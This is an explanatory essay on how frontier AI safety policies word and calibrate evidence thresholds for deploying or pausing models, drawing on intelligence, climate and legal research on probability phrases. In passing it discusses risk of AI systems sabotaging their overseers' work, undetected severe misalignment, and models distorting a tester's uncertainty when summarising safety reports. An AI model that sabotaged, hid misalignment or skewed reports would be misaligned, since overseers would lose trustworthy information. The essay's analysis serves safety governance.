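# How AI developers word and calibrate the evidence thresholds for deploying or pausing a model

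## What an evidence threshold is and how its wording sets the burden of proof

Frontier AI safety policies set out how the companies that build the most capable AI models will test them for severe dangers, and what the companies will do if they find any. The most common dangers covered are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write a policy, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had written one by December 2025.

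Most of these policies rest on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards or must not go ahead. Because tests of a model's abilities are imperfect, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the company treats a threshold as crossed, or as not crossed. This requirement is the evidential standard, and it sets the burden of proof by determining whether the company must show that its model is below the threshold or those who are worried must show that it is above. Developers specify the thresholds in much more detail than the evidential standard. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

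A decision maker raises a false alarm by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold when it had not, and makes a miss by treating the threshold as not crossed when it was. Whatever the quality of the tests, a stricter standard produces fewer misses but more false alarms.

### From a test result to a decision

Developers first evaluate the model with question sets, simulated attacks, and trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources. Testers also try to draw out the model's best performance, a practice called elicitation, because an attacker would do the same. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, describes how Anthropic tested versions of its models without their trained refusals, on the assumption that someone who stole a model could remove them. Anthropic combined the results with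 an informal forecast of whether the model would cross a threshold before the next round of tests.

The developer then compares the results with the threshold. If it judges that the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards, tests them, and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It releases the model if the residual risk is acceptable, and otherwise holds it back or stops developing it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now repeats this process as a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to the public, with a safety review before each step. The same document reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because the company needed more time to meet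 its safety standards.

Meta's 2026 policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, sets out a specific procedure for assessing cyberattack risk. Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises, each with one target and few defences. It scores them by "pass@10", the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If the model stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" risk and requires no further tests. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, it goes on to harder, more realistic exercises. Until those are finished, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and does not go ahead with the planned deployment. The rating stays "high" only if the model can do something like break through a realistic corporate network from end to end without setting off the standard alarms.

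The 75 per cent figure is an alert threshold, a score set below the dangerous level that triggers closer assessment. It is lower than it sounds, because a model needs to succeed in only about 13 per cent of single tries to reach 75 per cent over ten, if attempts at an exercise are independent and equally likely to succeed. The standard of evidence also changes during testing. Between the easy tests and the hard ones, Meta presumes danger, and the model stays where it is until someone shows otherwise. After the hard tests, Meta drops that presumption, and a "high" rating requires a demonstrated success.

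### The parts of a threshold sentence

Meta rates a model "high" if deploying it "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome". A threat scenario is a written account of how an attack or a failure might unfold. The sentence, together with the action attached to it, has four parts:

- the ability: contributing to a threat scenario
- the degree: "substantially"
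- the evidential verb: "could"
- the consequence: Meta deploys the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower"

Change any one of these and the same test results can lead to a different decision.

Whether a contribution is substantial depends on what people could do without the model, so the threshold always needs a baseline. In the policies that METR collected, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. A baseline that included rivals' current models would be far more lenient, since each new model adds only a little to what those already offer.

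The verb that sets the standard of evidence varies even more. Amazon acts when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, acts when a model's capabilities "could facilitate" a biological or cyber threat. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to models that "reach" a threshold, a verb that leaves open how sure anyone has to be. That text may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising it.

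Meta changed all four parts of its threshold sentence within about a year. The first version of its policy (Meta, 2025) tied the thresholds to whether a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model was "critical" if it would do so and no safeguard could remove the risk in the planned deployment, and the instruction for that level was "Stop development". A model that gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario was "high", with the instruction "Do not release". The 2026 version defines the thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and the instructions are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

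"Uniquely enable" is a hard test to meet. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in its piece *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that the word "uniquely" was unclear and narrowed the thresholds. On a strict reading, a model that gives an attacker a workable plan does not meet the test if another model would have done the same. The 2026 text removes much of this difficulty by counting partial help and by changing the rule that an outcome is in scope only if people cannot already bring it about with existing tools and resources. Meta now makes that comparison with a world that lacks general-purpose AI, so a rival's model no longer puts an outcome out of scope.

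The change may be smaller than it looks, though. The "high" level already required significant uplift in 2025, and "substantially contribute" is not obviously a lower degree than that. At this level the verb changed, from "provides" to "could". The "critical" level has widened more. A model that could "uniquely enable" a scenario still qualifies, but Meta now also applies the level when continued development alone could substantially contribute to one. The softer instructions are also partly a change of labels, since in both versions a "high" model can be released once safeguards reduce its risk to moderate. For a "critical" model, the 2025 text had Meta pause development if the model merely "appears to" uniquely enable a scenario. The 2026 text lets development continue if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" or, in the summary table, if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable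 levels", a vaguer condition. On balance, more models should meet the thresholds than before, and a pause is less often the first response.

The verb "could" is also ambiguous. "This model could help build a weapon" may mean that the model has the ability, which someone then has to establish, or only that no one has ruled it out. Meta leans towards the first meaning when it says that further evaluations will "establish" whether a model could substantially contribute. But a "moderate or lower" model is one that could *not* substantially contribute, which also needs establishing, so a model with inconclusive results fits neither description. For cyberattacks, the provisional "high" rating covers such a model. For biological and chemical weapons, Meta does something similar with different words: if testing "suggests" that a model has crossed the "high" threshold, Meta will not deploy it externally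 without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards hold up against attack, so stopping a release takes less evidence than resuming it.

### The ladder of standards

The standards in use can be roughly ordered by how much evidence they require before safeguards apply. In the table, the claim at issue is always that the model has crossed its threshold.

| Standard | Safeguards apply when | Who bears the burden of proof |
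|---|---|---|
| Plausible | there is a credible account of how the model might be past the threshold | The developer, once someone has given such an account |
| Cannot be ruled out | the evidence fails to exclude a crossing | The developer, who must show that the model is below the threshold |
| More likely than not | the probability of a crossing is above 50 per cent | Those who claim a crossing, though any margin over an even chance is enough |
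| Strong argument | the case for a crossing would persuade a sceptical reviewer | Those who claim a crossing |
| Demonstrated | tests have shown the dangerous ability itself | Those who claim a crossing, and remaining doubt counts against them |

The bottom two rungs could arguably change places. A risk is plausible only if there is some positive reason to suspect it, but it may be impossible to rule out simply because nobody has run a good test. The order here follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of the first policy of its kind. In its recommendations for AI systems that might sabotage the work of the people who rely on them, Anthropic accepts a fairly simple safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use) while the risk is "merely plausible". The burden of proof is on the developer throughout, but Anthropic expects more as the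 risk becomes "harder to rule out": restrictions on what the systems can access, monitoring, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive.

"Strong argument" is the phrase most likely to mislead, because its place on the ladder depends on what the argument must show. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model has crossed a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This is a strict form of the rule-out standard, under which safeguards apply unless the evidence excludes the danger. The same policy also sets a demanding standard for the evidence that would require a delay. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. If that evidence is unclear, the commitment does not apply, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing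 in other cases.

The gap between a strong argument for safety and a strong argument for danger can be wide, and real models fall into it. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) called this gap a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't support a strong argument that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time it ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. This is a precautionary designation, which treats a model as past a threshold without having established that it is. Given the same results, a developer working to the "demonstrated" standard would have released the models without the extra safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty weakened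 its case when it tried to persuade other companies and governments to act.

A developer can also become more confident that a model meets a threshold as evidence comes in. OpenAI earlier assessed that a model "might reach" its highest cyber threshold, then stated in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that "we now believe" it does.

The middle standard of proof, which civil courts call the preponderance of the evidence, is hard to find in the published texts. The phrase "more likely than not" does not appear in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in Meta's definitions of its risk levels, or in the general statements about capability thresholds that METR gathered from nine developers. The Meta and METR passages instead use "could", "may", "reach" and "demonstrate", which do not specify what to do at a probability of 40 or 60 per cent. A few policies give numerical cut-offs, but mostly for test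 scores or for harm. Experiments on probability phrases also give reason to doubt that every reader would interpret "more likely than not" the same way.

### Crossing a threshold and causing harm

The probability that a model has crossed a threshold is different from the probability that harm follows, which is usually far smaller. Even if a model can help a novice make a weapon, there may be no harm in a given year because no novice tries, or because those who try fail at a step the model cannot help with. Meta noted in 2025 that carrying out a threat scenario does not necessarily mean that the catastrophe can happen, because other barriers may remain.

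Policies often use a single verb to cover both how likely harm is and how sure the developer must be. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which models without extra safeguards "could pose severe risk". Here "could" describes whether the ability would lead to harm. How sure Google must be that a model has the ability depends on the protocols it uses to detect that a level has been reached. The Frontier Model Forum separates the two by using the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and size of harm. Such limits are standard in aviation, where engineers have failure data, but they are much harder to apply to AI, where there is little history to estimate from. Capability thresholds are popular largely because developers can measure abilities more easily than risks.

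Anthropic's periodic risk reports must assess the risk left over after safeguards and separately discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its claims about harm in degrees of likelihood, and these claims don't establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For example, the report argues that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model with harmful aims across many situations) is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

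### How the costs of error set the standard

Which rung is right depends on what each error costs, and a short derivation shows how. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, such as a needless delay or safeguards that turn away legitimate users. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, counted as the loss that acting would have prevented, less what acting would have cost. A developer who acts loses *F* if the model was in fact below the line, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*F*. A developer who does not act loses *M* if the model was above it, for an expected loss of *pM*. Acting is better when

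$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent, and "more likely than not" is the right standard. This is roughly the situation in a civil suit, where a wrong verdict hurts one party about as much as the opposite error would hurt the other. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off drops to 1/20, or 5 per cent, and something like "cannot be ruled out" becomes the sensible wording. By the same formula, a developer that waits until it is 95 per cent sure before acting is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. If "demonstrated" means 95 per cent certainty, it implies that ratio, which few would defend for a pandemic weapon.

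*M* depends on the chance of harm. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm, and that a model past the threshold, released without safeguards, has a 1 per cent chance of causing one. If we ignore the smaller downside of the safeguards, *M* is 19 times *F*, which gives the 5 per cent cut-off again. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 instead, *M* is only 0.19 times *F*, and the developer should wait until it is about 84 per cent sure that the model has crossed the threshold before acting. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and on how bad a catastrophe would be, but want very different standards because they disagree about how likely a model past the threshold is to cause one.

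*F* depends on the action the threshold triggers, so under the formula a single standard would not suit every action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the point at which biological capabilities may call for "further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards", but taking one of these actions needlessly does far less harm than taking the other. If the cut-off for a safeguard is 5 per cent, and a needless halt is ten times as bad as a needless safeguard while a miss is equally bad in both cases, the cut-off for halting is 10/29, or about 34 per cent. In practice it should probably be higher still, because safeguards already in place reduce the harm a halt can prevent. If needless testing is a tenth as bad as a needless safeguard, another round of tests is worth running at a probability of about half a per cent, provided the tests would catch the danger.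 A developer can therefore consistently require less evidence for further testing than for stopping, although "crossed" then has a different meaning at each step.

The formula leaves open whose losses to count. The developer bears most of *F* in lost time and revenue, while a catastrophe falls mainly on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high from everyone else's point of view. Competition also raises the cut-off. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. If that is right, a needless pause does harm beyond the company's own delay, and a justified one prevents less harm than it would if every developer stopped.

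## How people read "more likely than not" and other probability phrases

The cost formula gives a cut-off as a number, but policies and test reports mostly use words. A 50 per cent cut-off only works if the tester who writes "more likely than not" and the executive who reads it have the same number in mind. Intelligence officers and psychologists have studied such phrases for decades and have mostly found that writers and readers attach different numbers to them, often very different ones.

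Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes the best-known case. Kent sat on the board that wrote the US government's joint intelligence forecasts. In March 1951 the board warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the State Department's head of policy planning asked Kent what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the planner, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

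This example involves only one sentence and a handful of people, and it was recalled 13 years later. But the board members were experts who had argued over the text together, and agreeing on the words had hidden their disagreement about the risk. Members of a safety committee who sign off on "we cannot rule out" could also disagree about the risk without realizing it.

Kent's remedy was a table that assigned odds to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. He reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for it. By his rules, Meta's phrase "could substantially contribute" conveys no odds. He treated "we believe", which OpenAI used when it placed a model at its highest cyber level, as a synonym for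 "probable". Neither company has adopted Kent's vocabulary, and few of his colleagues did. A later CIA survey by Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents and much disagreement about the other expressions.

### Official scales

Two official scales now do what Kent wanted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has used one in its reports since the 2000s. The version below is from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The other scale comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. In *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, ODNI gives analysts two sets of seven terms and tells them to use one or the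 other.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence (ICD 203) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| More likely than not | above 50%, up to 100% | not on the scale |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
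| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 per cent probability is "very likely", "likely" and "more likely than not". The intelligence bands meet only at their edges. Even the IPCC puts "more likely than not" in a footnote, among extra terms that authors may use when appropriate.

Suppose a policy requires a halt if a model has "more likely than not" crossed a threshold, and the testers put the probability at 52 per cent. An IPCC author could correctly report this as "more likely than not" or as "about as likely as not". An intelligence analyst would have to write "roughly even chance". That phrase covers 45 to 55 per cent, so the reader could not tell whether the condition for a halt had been met.

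The low end of the probability scale matters more for a rule-out standard. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic calls undetected severe misalignment "very unlikely". The phrase means 0 to 10 per cent on the IPCC scale and 5 to 20 per cent on the intelligence scale. If the cut-off for action were 5 per cent, a "very unlikely" danger could be above or below it on the IPCC scale, but would always be at or above it on the intelligence scale.

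Neither scale has an entry for "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, the phrase fits any probability above zero, including 90 per cent. Teigen's 2022 review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, lists it with "risk remains" among expressions that an earlier researcher found too indeterminate to be useful. A policy that uses the phrase still has to specify how small the probability must be before the danger counts as ruled out.

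Both bodies also separate likelihood, which is the probability of the event, from confidence, which reflects the evidence behind the judgment. A tester may think there is a 10 per cent chance a model has crossed a threshold but have little confidence in the figure because the only trial was small. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. It did not define the confidence levels, though, and according to a study from National Intelligence University, this is why the agencies have struggled to apply the guidance. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. This matters for inconclusive safety tests, because an even chance is far above a 5 per cent cut-off in the cost formula. An uninformative test leaves the probability roughly where it was before, which may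 be well below or well above 50 per cent.

### Whether readers follow the scales

A scale helps only if readers use it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they moved a slider to show the probability they thought the IPCC authors had in mind, and then the lowest and highest values those authors might have meant. A control group saw only the sentences. A second group could open the IPCC's table of phrase definitions at any time, and two more groups saw a numerical range next to each probability phrase.

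One of the sentences said it was "more likely than not" that human influence had increased the risk of heat waves. The researchers counted a reader's range as consistent with the official meaning if all of it lay above 50 per cent. In the control group of 65 people, 40 per cent gave such a range, 57 per cent gave one that ran from below 50 to above it, and 3 per cent gave one entirely below 50. So most of these readers thought the phrase could mean a probability under 50 per cent, although the words seem to exclude it. The group with access to the table did about the same, at 42 per cent, perhaps because the IPCC guidelines of the time did not list the phrase.

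That result rests on a single sentence about a politically charged subject, and some people may have set the slider carelessly. Even so, "more likely than not" did better than the other phrases. Only 3 per cent of the control group gave a range for "very likely" that fell within the official range, partly because a range has to be much narrower to fit above 90 per cent than above 50.

The same group later repeated the work on a much larger scale. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the study, which Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 25 samples and 17 languages, using eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where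 Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, while the IPCC means at least 90 per cent.

Reading probability phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the writer meant causes errors in both directions. Suppose a company will halt training if it is at least 80 per cent sure that a model is past a threshold. Its testers are 92 per cent sure and write "very likely", but the board reads this as 70 per cent and lets training continue when the company's own rule called for a halt. Now suppose another company adds safeguards once the chance reaches 5 per cent. If its testers write "very unlikely" for a 3 per cent chance and the board reads this as 15 per cent, the company adds safeguards that its testers would not have called for.

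Readers do not pull every phrase toward 50 per cent. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. The statements used the same four phrases, now with the ICD 203 meanings. Readers moderated the extreme phrases, as in the climate studies, but took "likely" and "unlikely" as slightly stronger than the scale does. Their best estimates averaged 73 and 29 per cent, compared with official midpoints of 67.5 and 32.5. An earlier survey by Budescu's group, which Wintle and colleagues cite for comparison, had found averages only ten points apart, at 54 per cent for "likely" and 44 per cent for "unlikely".

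How people read a probability phrase also depends on the subject and the language. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which people gave numbers for a total of 145 different phrases. "Very likely" averaged 84 per cent, with wide variation within and between studies. *Lost in translation* compared how British and Chinese people read the IPCC's phrases, and found that the Chinese readings were much further from the official meanings and varied more. Several Chinese companies publish AI safety policies, so a threshold phrase translated word for word may not set the same standard.

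None of these studies tested a decision about releasing or pausing an AI model. The participants were mostly members of the public who read isolated sentences, had nothing at stake, and could not ask the author what a word meant. Members of a safety committee meet repeatedly and can ask. That could help them learn one another's usage, since several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses these phrases fairly consistently and that most of the variation is between people. However, Kent's board had not learned its members' usage after producing 28 earlier estimates. Committee members also have a stake in the answer. In the climate studies, people's readings varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, although Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for the intelligence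 statements. It is not known whether an executive under pressure to launch reads "unlikely" as a smaller number than a safety researcher does, but a developer could test this on its own staff in an afternoon.

### Printing the number beside the phrase

Wintle and colleagues also tested ways of helping readers. They measured the overlap between each reader's range and the official one as a share of their combined span. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official band is 5 to 20 per cent, the ranges share 10 of 19 points, or about 53 per cent.

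| How the statement appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of meanings | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the reader hovers over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range printed in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the readers with a link clicked on it, and those who did looked up about two phrases in eight. In the 2014 study, people opened the table only one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues report that printing the range in that study raised average consistency from 27 to 40 per cent, a smaller gain than in their own study and from a lower starting point. They suggest that the IPCC's overlapping ranges may confuse people, because it is not obvious that "likely" covers 99 per cent. Since readers so rarely look phrases up, a glossary at the back of a safety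 policy will probably do little for the people who read the reports. The range has to go in the sentence, and even then about one best estimate in five fell outside it.

The order of words and numbers also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people matched phrases containing both to possible outcomes. Those who saw "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant that the thing would not happen. When people saw "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers spread fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one.

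Another approach is to change the scale to fit the readers. Budescu and other colleagues derived an alternative set of ranges from the numbers Americans attached to the phrases in daily use. When they rescored the same Australian and British answers against these ranges, consistency was around 40 per cent, compared with 26 per cent under the IPCC's. The drawback is that people use even the strongest everyday phrases for fairly moderate probabilities, so a developer that needs to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 5 per cent risk will have to state the number.

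Many analysts resist numbers because a percentage suggests a measurement that nobody made. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who had written or edited thousands of assessments objects that the ICD 203 bands require overly fine distinctions, and estimates that only a tiny percentage of those assessments used them. The objection is fair for a figure like 37 per cent, but much weaker for a range, which can be as wide as the evidence requires. Practice may also reduce the discomfort. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its phrases between 2004 and 2011. Staff resisted at first and then got used to it, and the unit's head reported that they paid more attention to their judgments. A company whose evidence threshold is "more likely than not" has a further reason to accept rough numbers. It has already committed itself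 to deciding whether a probability is above 50 per cent, and leaving the number out of the report hides how it decided.

### Phrases that point in opposite directions

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead to different decisions. A phrase also draws attention either to the event happening or to its not happening, a property Teigen calls directionality. He and Wibecke Brun, another psychologist, found this by asking people to complete sentences. People usually continue "There is a chance that she will win, because..." with reasons why she might win, such as her skill, while they continue "It is uncertain that she will win, because..." with reasons why she might not, such as the strength of her opponent. Even "a slight possibility" mostly prompts reasons in favour, so the effect does not depend on the probability being high.

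In one experiment, people read about Marianne, a patient considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 per cent. In a group given only a numerical probability, 58 per cent advised her to try it.

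Suppose testers think a model has a 10 per cent chance of being past a threshold. "It is unlikely that the model has crossed the threshold" and "We cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold" are then both true. The first sentence points towards safety, and a reader asked to continue it would list the tests the model failed. The second points towards danger, because it denies that the danger can be excluded, and a reader would probably continue with the tests the model passed or the ones nobody ran. If the migraine result carries over, a board that reads the first sentence will be more willing to release the model than a board that reads the second, even though both have the same evidence. The experiment concerned a personal medical choice, and AI policies attach specific actions to specific phrases, which should limit the effect. It will be strongest where a policy leaves the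 decision to judgment.

People's choice between such phrases depends partly on how an estimate has changed. Teigen reports that people call an estimate that has risen from 30 to 60 per cent "probable", and one that has dropped from 90 to 60 per cent "not certain". Someone who has watched test scores climb over several models will tend to write a more alarming sentence than someone who expected worse, even if both hold the same estimate. Phrasing also matters when experts agree. When two financial advisers both say that a gain is "rather likely", listeners conclude that it is "quite likely", but if both say it is "not completely certain", listeners lower their estimate. Two reviewers who both think that a model is 70 per cent likely to be below a threshold could reassure a board or worry it, depending on which of these phrases they use.

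Politeness also distorts the message. Doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, to soften the news. Patients often recognise this, but sometimes take the word literally. Mastrandrea and colleagues also note evidence that readers interpret a phrase differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are. Both effects are a particular worry for AI thresholds, because these concern catastrophes and employees often have to report on them to the people whose product is at stake.

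The simplest protection against directional wording is to state both probabilities, as in "a 10 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold and a 90 per cent chance that it has not". The IPCC guidance recommends such reciprocal statements for value-laden outcomes. The second clause adds no information, but it makes the writer's framing less likely to determine the reader's conclusion.

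### Standards of proof in court

"More likely than not" has its longest record of use in civil courts, and judges who are willing to give a number mostly agree on what it means. For *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein asked the judges of his federal district court in New York to put percentages on the standards of proof. All of them put the civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, at 51 per cent or just above 50. They agreed less about the stricter standards. Their figures for proof beyond reasonable doubt ran from 76 to 95 per cent, and one judge declined to give one.

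People without legal training interpret "preponderance of the evidence" as a higher standard than judges do. In a survey published in 1971, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges, jurors and students to quantify standards of proof, and jurors put preponderance at roughly 75 per cent, well above the judges' figure. An executive without legal training applying a "preponderance" standard may therefore wait for considerably more evidence than it requires, and so miss dangers it was meant to catch.

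Jurors seem to apply standards of proof more as the law intends when the standards are stated as numbers. In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton had mock jurors decide civil cases under one of three standards: preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some read the usual legal definition of their standard, and others read a definition stated as a probability. Stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff when jurors read the numerical definitions, but not when they read the legal ones.

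This experiment is closer to a safety committee's work than the reading studies are, because the participants had to weigh evidence and reach a decision. If the result generalises, replacing "more likely than not" with "strong argument" in a policy may change decisions less than the drafters expect, unless they also state the probability they mean. However, the experiment doesn't show that the jurors' estimates were accurate. A numerical standard sets the threshold, but a decision can still be wrong if the estimate compared with it is wrong.

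### Thresholds with several conditions

Courts have also run into a difficulty with arithmetic, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made well known in the 1970s. A civil claim usually has several elements, such as negligence and causation, and the claimant has to prove each of them on the balance of probabilities. If two elements are independent and each is 60 per cent likely, the probability that both hold is

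$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36.$$

The claimant wins on each element, and so wins the case, although the claim as a whole is probably false.

Capability thresholds have the same structure. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen and its help goes substantially beyond what existing tools provide. Testers give each condition a 60 per cent probability. Under a "more likely than not" standard, a committee will find that the model has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards will apply, if it votes on the two conditions separately but not if it votes on them together.

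The figure of 36 per cent depends on independence. In general,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A).$$

If a model that can guide a novice has a 90 per cent chance of doing so substantially better than existing tools, the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, and both procedures give the same answer. If each condition is 60 per cent likely, the joint probability can be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, depending on how the conditions are related. If the conditions are independent, a joint probability of 50 per cent requires each to be about 71 per cent likely when there are two, 79 per cent when there are three, and 87 per cent when there are five. Each qualification added to a threshold therefore makes it harder to meet, even if the qualification looks reasonable.

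The opposite happens when any one of several conditions is enough. Meta rates a model "high" if it could substantially contribute to *any* of its threat scenarios. With ten independent scenarios at 7 per cent each, the probability that the model contributes to at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. The model has more likely than not crossed the threshold, even though each scenario looks remote on its own. Real scenarios share many underlying skills, which would lower the figure, but a developer that reviews them one by one will still understate the total. The same arithmetic applies to a rule-out standard. A developer that accepts a 5 per cent chance of error on each of ten independent thresholds has about a 40 per cent chance of being wrong on at least one.

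People are bad at combining probabilities by intuition. Teigen notes that their numerical judgments often break the conjunction rule, under which two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. The IPCC guidance suggests evaluating causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. For a safety policy, that would mean estimating the probability of the first condition, then of the second assuming the first holds, and multiplying them. Some legal scholars reply to Cohen that juries compare each side's whole story rather than multiply probabilities. A safety committee could likewise ask whether "past the threshold" explains the test results better than "below it". That avoids the paradox, but it doesn't produce a probability to compare with a cut-off of 5 or 34 per cent.

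### How language models use the phrases

Language models now help to draft and summarise reports, so they can change a tester's wording before it reaches the decision maker. For *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Catarina Belém and colleagues gave ten models statements in which a speaker expressed some degree of belief, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Seven of the ten matched phrases to numbers roughly as people do. But whether the statement was actually true affected the models' answers much more than people's, because the models' own knowledge influenced how they interpreted the speaker's uncertainty. A model summarising a safety report could therefore make a tester's "unlikely" weaker or stronger, depending on the model's own estimate of the danger.

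*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Zhisheng Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared models with earlier human surveys and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 interpreted some phrases as people did but not others, with further differences when the prompts were in Chinese. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty when answering questions, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, they were wrong in an average of 47 per cent of their confident answers.

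All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, and the newer ones may well do better. A company can check its own model by having it summarise test reports that contain known probabilities, then asking staff what numbers they take from the summaries. Routine comparisons between a report and later copies are much easier when the report uses figures. Anyone can see whether "10 per cent" in the testers' report is still 10 per cent in the board's copy, but a change from "cannot be ruled out" to "unlikely" is easy to miss because both versions may be accurate.

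## Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4: acting because a danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stronger safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. It added them because it could no longer show that they were unnecessary, although it had not concluded that the model needed them. This is probably the clearest published example of a developer acting on the "cannot be ruled out" standard, and Anthropic released enough test results for outsiders to check how the standard worked.

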